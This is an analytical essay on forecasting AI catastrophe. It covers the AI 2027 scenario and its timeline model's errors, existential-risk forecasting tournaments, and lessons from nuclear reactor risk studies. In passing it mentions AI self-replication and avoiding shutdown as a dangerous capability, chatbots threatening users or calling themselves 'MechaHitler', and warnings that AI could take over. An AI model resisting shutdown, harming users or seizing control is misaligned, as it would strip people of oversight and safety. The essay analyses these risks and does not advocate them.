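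People who multiply the probabilities of each step in a scenario can also include a step that a catastrophe does not need. For example, a calculation that requires an intelligence explosion gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, because large numbers of less capable systems might also be dangerous. The remaining probability includes other catastrophes as well as safe outcomes.

The 70% chance of at least one route occurring holds only if the three routes are independent. Suppose all three require AI to automate AI research but are otherwise independent, and there is a 50% chance that it will. Each route would then have a 66% chance if AI does automate research and no chance if it doesn't, and the chance of at least one would fall to 48%. If the three routes always occurred together, the chance would be 33%.

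Imagining more routes to an AI catastrophe to fill out an incomplete list can inflate the total probability assigned to them. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which experts worked through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Each future had become easier to imagine, and the experts had raised its probability without lowering the others enough. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers Tetlock called foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters. Anyone who lists routes to an AI catastrophe should therefore also list the ways of avoiding one, and make the probabilities of all of them add up to 100%.

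### What the detail in AI 2027 is for

*AI 2027* has practically no chance of happening exactly as written, and it never suggests otherwise. The story is concrete partly so that people can check it, and critics can dispute, for example, the fourfold speed-up in March 2027. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in November 2025 that events seemed to be running somewhat slower than the story.

A less probable forecast can be more useful. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a prediction that inflation will be between 6% and 9%, which is more likely to be wrong than a prediction of 3% to 12% but is more informative. The value of a detail in *AI 2027* depends on how much of the story depends on it. A reader can doubt the date of the Chinese theft and still accept nearly all of the story, but most of the later events require that AI could make research four times faster.

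The authors' other defence is that 2027 was their modal year, not their median, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a milestone has an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive in 2027.

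When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for human-level general AI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared its old mode (the single most likely year) with a date from its new model. The comparison made the change look larger than it was, since Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years, to the end of 2030. The project admitted that it had not displayed its earlier medians very prominently.

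Choosing the most likely outcome at every point can still produce an unlikely story. If each of ten independent developments has an 80% chance of arriving on time, there is only an 11% chance that all of them do. When surprises mostly cause delays, events in a story built this way will usually happen too early. Such a story can still be worth preparing for, as the AI Futures Project argues by comparing *AI 2027* to military war games about Taiwan. But officers can use a war game to prepare for an invasion without learning how likely one is, whereas the project also published a model that gave probabilities.

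### The dispute over the dates

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist by profession, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examined the code behind the forecast of a superhuman coder. The main target was the accelerating curve in the simpler of the project's two methods. With a first doubling of task length in 4.5 months and each later one 10% quicker, the doubling times add up as

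4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches tasks of infinite length after 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The limit depends only on the first doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling time is than the last. The original model fixed that reduction at 10% and allowed no uncertainty about it. With a 5% reduction the limit would be 90 months away, and with 15% it would be 30.

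The AI Futures Project answered in full that December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. On the starting point, it reasonably replies that if AI could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks today, the team would also assume a much slower first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, whatever the date. They also argue that AI which outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no limit on this measure, so the curve must eventually rise faster than a steady exponential. That is a reason to expect acceleration at some point if such AI is ever built, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration would begin or how strong it would be. Lifland tried to estimate the strength from his own experience of coding, and got about 7% per doubling when he compared tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and about 30% when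 he compared weeks with years.

There were only 11 data points, too few to choose between different curves, and titotal drew six that someone could defend as fitting them, without endorsing any. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need to handle tasks that take ten years.

| Assumption about progress | Date for Jurkovic's threshold | Date for Lifland's threshold |
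|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The project's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues steadily | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Progress speeds up gradually, as in all the data so far | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The long-run pace continues steadily | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress soon levels off | never | never |

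The project agreed with this criticism and joked that the passage would have suited its own blog.

In the second, more complex method, the team fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. But the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the fitted curve. Lifland said the curve had "informed" those dates. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the chosen dates in a table, but still thought the write-up was misleading. The project conceded that it had combined the parts of this method badly.

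The most productive test was to run the simpler model backwards. The model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The team traced the mismatch to a bug, and fixing it made the median date about nine months later. After further corrections, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median in this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid both critics $500 but rejected most of titotal's criticisms and argued that a 30% chance was still a serious possibility.

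The replacement model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), moved the date much further. With Lifland's median inputs, and AI acceleration included in both versions, the forecast for a superhuman coder went from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from expecting AI to help less before then, partly because the old model had ignored that software discoveries get harder to make. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. Updated inputs added the last year, but only about seven months of that came from measurements showing slower progress than Lifland had assumed. Most of the change therefore came from the team noticing what it had left out, which suggests that the old model's range of dates was too narrow. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports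 slightly shorter timelines and better evidence.

### What a model adds when its inputs are judgements

According to titotal, a model needs a strong theoretical basis or a good match with existing data before people base important decisions on it, and this one had neither. The AI Futures Project replies that without a model people have only "vibes", and that having both is better. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which takes years to pay off. They must assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, even if they refuse to name a date. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on LessWrong, also accepts much of the technical critique but argues that titotal is too confident about the philosophical conclusions.

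Lifland's example shows why a forecaster might want a model, but it gives other people little reason to accept the result. The project acknowledges that many of the new model's inputs are intuitive guesses, and the forecasters also adjust its output by intuition. In December 2025, Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's date for full automation of coding, and Kokotajlo added one year. If people choose a model's inputs and would have changed them had the answer looked wrong, the model's agreement with their expectations is weak evidence that those expectations are right.

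A model is better evidence when it surprises the people who made it. In December 2024, Lifland shortened his median from 2035 to 2032, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. A few months later, the reasoning behind the second method helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his median from 2027 to 2028. The model therefore did not just reflect what each of them already thought, though both were still relying on inputs that people had guessed.

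Publishing the model also let outsiders find errors. For example, titotal ran the code backwards and showed that the model conflicted with one forecaster's own estimate, which is a more specific criticism than calling a story implausible. Readers can also change an input and see how far the date moves. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with a steady one delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Researchers can use such comparisons to find which assumption most needs evidence, even if nobody yet trusts the date.

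The result is still a forecaster's judgement, though more consistent and easier to check, and it deserves about as much trust as that forecaster's judgement has earned elsewhere. It also covers only part of the scenario. In the example with five steps at 80% each, becoming certain that AI will automate AI research would raise the probability of the whole scenario from 33% to only 41%.

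## How well forecasters have done, and what that shows about catastrophe

Forecasters earn trust through their scored results on questions whose answers are now known. Several groups now have such a track record on AI, but it mostly covers how capable AI systems would become and includes very little about the harm they might do.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and written reasons in a four-stage process. The institute offered prizes for good explanations because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade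 one another.

An AI catastrophe, for the tournament's purposes, meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median estimates:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
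| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and the tournament's experts were not typical of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% therefore doesn't show what AI experts in general believe.

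Estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("one in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but nobody had tested this.

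The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI. Yet when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, they gave AI the largest share, as did the experts. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI was underfunded.

### Scoring a forecast about 2100

Nobody can check these forecasts against events until 2100, so the institute used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe its basic form in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. They can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered. If everyone expects the others to study the question and report their best guess, the surest way to predict that guess is to study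 the question too. The researchers call this a "silver-standard" method because it is only a proxy for comparing forecasts with events. On short-range questions, people who do well under reciprocal scoring also tend to predict events accurately.

In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted other people's answers best gave lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people.

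These results are weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. The superforecasters did better than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know what their friends think.

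Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. If both teams say 0.4% and the true risk is 10%, both can get perfect scores. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the published medians give participants in future tournaments an obvious number to copy. Estimates could then converge without anyone learning more about the risk.

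### Why so few people changed their minds

The tournament changed few minds, even among the most active participants. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may have been looking for support for what they already believed rather than weighing the evidence methodically, on questions where no outcome would soon embarrass them. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how much risk other participants saw.

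Some participants gave more ordinary explanations. They argued in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had to work through other people's hasty notes. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk was getting more attention after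 the release of GPT-4.

The two groups disagreed almost entirely about what would happen once powerful AI existed. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also had similar expectations about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant put it at 88%. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate of powerful AI gives a rough idea of how likely it thought catastrophe would be if such AI existed, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group.

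The two groups disagreed, for instance, about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also expected events to move at very different speeds, with the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future at 2045 and the sceptics' at 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

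These differences reflected broader views about the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more.

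Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. On those figures, most of the disagreement will remain in 2030.

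### Two forecasters who look the same

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when argument can't settle who is right about a very rare event, even a superb forecasting record would not help us decide whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always states it, while G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk.

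We can estimate how long it would take to tell F and G apart using logarithmic scoring, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is only about 0.01, because a forecast of 1% lowers the score very little when the event does not happen. Across all events, F's average advantage is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

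Luck affects the scores much more than this. The variance of a score on one question is about 0.1, so after *N* questions luck typically moves the average by

√(0.1 / *N*)

With 100 million questions, that is about 0.00003, well below F's advantage. Under the Brier score, which measures a forecast's squared error, the advantage is about a hundred times smaller, so detecting it would take around a trillion questions.

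However, the number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and the luck in each set hides the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, the luck would mostly cancel out, and about 140,000 questions would be enough under logarithmic scoring. If those questions all concerned events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. Checking a single forecaster can take even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and the estimates are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

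Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration undetectable. But to detect it for AI, we would need hundreds of rare events that resolve soon and resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the same forecasting skill to apply. Nobody has such a reference class, and that is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

They also point out that logarithmic scoring penalizes underestimates severely. Someone who gives an event no chance and then sees it happen receives an infinitely bad score. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster has reason to report the higher end of their range. Strictly, the best report under logarithmic scoring is the average of the range, weighted by likelihood. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million should report about 1%. That is also the right number to use when weighing the cost of a measure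 against the expected loss.

### The tournament's first results

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

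| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome roughly two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. These likelihood ratios favour the experts' view of AI progress. But we shouldn't multiply them as if they were independent, since faster general progress would have raised all four results.

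The experts were not better at predicting technology in general. Both groups expected too much of green technology, the experts more so. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have been more accurate about AI than about hydrogen. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

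Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue, or even one that assumed no change. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

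The institute had hoped to learn whose long-range estimates to trust by checking who was most accurate in the short run, but people with accurate short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about AI, nuclear war or pandemics than people with inaccurate ones. So neither the superforecasters' skill nor the experts' better guesses about benchmarks is a reason to prefer that group's estimate, which was 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts.

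### Forecasts since 2025

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents it as a way to map the full range of views on AI. The panel for *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and researchers at think tanks, a broader group than the tournament's 30 or so AI experts. The panel also repeats some questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked one from summer 2025 again to see how forecasts had changed.

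Some of the panel's forecasts are now old enough to check. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared them and other predictions with about 18 months of progress. Todd was on the panel, and his forecasts for the first two tests below were higher than most.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
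| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

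Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. The slow end is three times as long as predicted, which is a large error for anyone planning around the date.

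Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

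Todd attributes some of his errors to uncertainty about which of two trends would continue. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one, and the faster pace continued. His account fits the tournament's finding that people struggle to beat a rule that extends the current trend, though anyone using that rule must still decide which trend is current.

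Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level general AI by 2030, so his conclusion fits his earlier position. But he was open about his misses, and two of the five formal forecasts he reviewed predicted much slower progress than occurred. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. People could expect rapid technical progress without knowing how it would affect the world.

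Detailed models made similar mistakes. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy forecast powerful AI by estimating how much computation it would need, and Karnofsky drew on her work. According to Scott Alexander's later assessment, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%, an error large enough to make the whole estimate wrong.

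### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own story, *AI 2027*, by comparing its measurable predictions with events. They expressed the result as a pace. If the story placed an advance 12 months after its start and the advance took 16 months, the pace would be 75%. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised it to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

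The result depends a good deal on how the predictions are combined. In February, the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and they did not want that subject to dominate.

Many of the story's descriptions also held up. Coding agents became useful in 2025 while assistants for everyday chores struggled to catch on, roughly as the story described. The best Chinese models in the story were about six months behind the American ones, and in August 2026 the project estimated the real gap at about four months. But the story's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, when the real lead at the end of 2025 was two months at most. In the story, China also merges its AI companies into a national project, which it had not done by mid-2026. The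 public paid less attention to AI than predicted, at least according to the survey the team had chosen, and the team called this its biggest error.

The grading is useful because the predictions were specific and the authors published their method, but they chose the measures and judged the less precise claims themselves. They admitted that some predictions were easy because they described things that were already true when the story came out. The authors should also have expected a pace below 100%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander had suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means he thought there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

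Most of the story depends on the prediction that AI would speed up AI research, which had one of the weakest results until the autumn of 2026. The measured speed-up was well behind the story's, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

### Later, then sharply earlier

The AI Futures Project moved its own forecast dates later during 2025, partly because it had found errors in its first model. In 2026 it moved them earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that progress in coding had been faster than the team expected, and another update in August made the dates earlier still. The table gives the median dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it.

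| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070.

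The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this even odds of happening before 2029.

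Less than three months earlier, even the version of the project's model with Kokotajlo's inputs had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance should still happen now and then, so one surprise does not prove the model wrong. But if a rival model had given the same result a 40% chance, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one. How surprising the result is also depends on how accurate the 1.7 figure is, and METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate.

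Lifland and colleagues kept the model but used only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required a match with a smaller speed-up in May. Several simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Keeping only the matching futures is a sound way to learn from a surprise if the model is basically right, but if it is missing something important, those futures may still be poor guides to what comes next. The team looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

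Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many people who remain sceptical. Those who changed their forecasts were largely reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

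### What carries over to catastrophe

This record is good evidence about the first step of the argument, that AI will automate AI research. People who expected rapid progress did better than people who did not, so we should give their next forecasts of AI's abilities more weight. Narayanan and Kapoor, who approve of forecasting such milestones, warn that test scores may be weak evidence of how well AI does real work.

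The forecasters' record is much weaker evidence about whether capable AI would cause a catastrophe. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that human-level general AI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had been completely wrong about whether such AI would arrive by then, correcting that error would have raised their estimate only to about 1%, still well below the experts', because the two groups also disagreed about what the AI would do.

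The superforecasters' errors are a reason to trust their estimate of 0.38% somewhat less, but they don't show what the right number is. The errors would matter more if they came from a general expectation that the world changes slowly, because the same expectation may have lowered the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe. The sceptics in the follow-up study did reason partly in this way. But in the tournament's results, accuracy had no relationship with concern about AI, and the experts' greater faith in rapid change made their forecasts on hydrogen and carbon capture less accurate.

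Forecasters have almost no track record on harm itself. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when they had threatened users or told them to die. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo listed this as a possible counterexample but were unsure whether it counted, because users had partly provoked it. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that people can grade test scores and revenue rigorously, but cannot grade a claim that a model has acceptable goals until something goes wrong.

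Waiting for the tournament's questions about catastrophe to resolve will not help much either. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.35%. If none happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.003, so the outcome would be almost no evidence about which group was right.

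We also cannot assume that general accuracy carries over to the most serious questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

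Forecasters' past underestimates of AI do not show that today's forecasts are right, or that they are still too slow. Forecasters learn from their mistakes and can overcorrect. Todd thinks he had fixed his main errors by the end of 2025, and if others did the same, we cannot simply keep moving their dates earlier. In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, just before progress proved faster than it expected. It then moved them earlier, which could also turn out to be a mistake.

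People will at least be able to check the November forecast fairly soon, since it gives 2027 as the likely date for a superhuman AI researcher. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the forecasters are calling for such a slowdown. If governments or companies follow that advice, the date could pass without showing whether the forecast was right.

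## How risk analysts treat events that have never happened

Nobody can score forecasters on AI catastrophes, but other fields have also needed a probability for a disaster that had never happened. In 1972 the American government wanted to know how likely a nuclear reactor was to overheat, melt its core and release radioactive material. No commercial reactor had done so. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that engineers had until then worked largely without such probabilities. They chose a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, designed it on pessimistic assumptions and added several layers of protection. A government study in 1957 had estimated how much harm a large accident could do, but officials at the time did not think anyone could estimate its likelihood.

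Sixty people then spent three years and about $4 million on the attempt. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

### Building an accident out of its parts

The operating record could not settle how often meltdowns happen. Reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. If the true rate were one meltdown per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be 82%. If it were one per 20,000, the chance would be 99%. The record is therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one.

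Rasmussen's team instead broke the accident down into failures of individual parts, which are much more common. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree runs backwards from the failure of a system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Engineers had data on failures of pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if it never had.

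Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and either of two emergency pumps can then keep the core cool. If each pump fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and this path leads to a meltdown once in 10 million reactor-years. But a single cause, such as a flood, may disable both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one pump failure in 20 is of this kind, both pumps fail about six times in 10,000 attempts, and a meltdown by this path is about six times as likely.

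After screening thousands of possible paths, the team estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors running, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a meltdown each year. They expected the most likely kind of meltdown to kill nobody. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and noted that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many people in an American city.

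### What the reviewers objected to

Critics attacked these calculations, and in 1977 the commission asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review them. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure its stated margin of error, a factor of five in either direction, was too small.

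Lewis and colleagues' most striking example was an estimate of the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop a reactor's chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts, so if failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion. If one failure in 100 affected every rod, all three would fail once in a million. The team making the estimate treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and that it would have been better to report a range.

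Even critics who thought the study too pessimistic agreed that it understated its margin of error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study with operating experience, cites a milder industry report, which allowed that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

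Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgement itself, and pointed out that the final odds at a racecourse are subjective yet match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors have seen many races, and the reactor engineers mostly judged steps they had experience of, rather than simply guessing the probability of a meltdown. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, participants estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe as a whole.

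*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough judgements with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 after engineers gave warnings that had no large statistical trials behind them. It argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities. That is a good reason to listen to a warning that lacks statistics. However, the engineers were worried about a particular seal, and they had seen damage to such seals after earlier flights. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI system trying to overpower a government.

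In January 1979 the commission accepted the review and told its staff to use the method cautiously. In a Nuclear Regulatory Commission history, an official recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". That March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was giving these risks too little attention. The team had used its trees to find the right weaknesses, even though nobody could trust the final probability.

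Later accidents also showed the importance of common causes. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once, and three cores melted. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, five cores have melted in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000. This rate is only a loose check on the estimate of one per 20,000, because it includes reactor designs that Rasmussen's team did not study.

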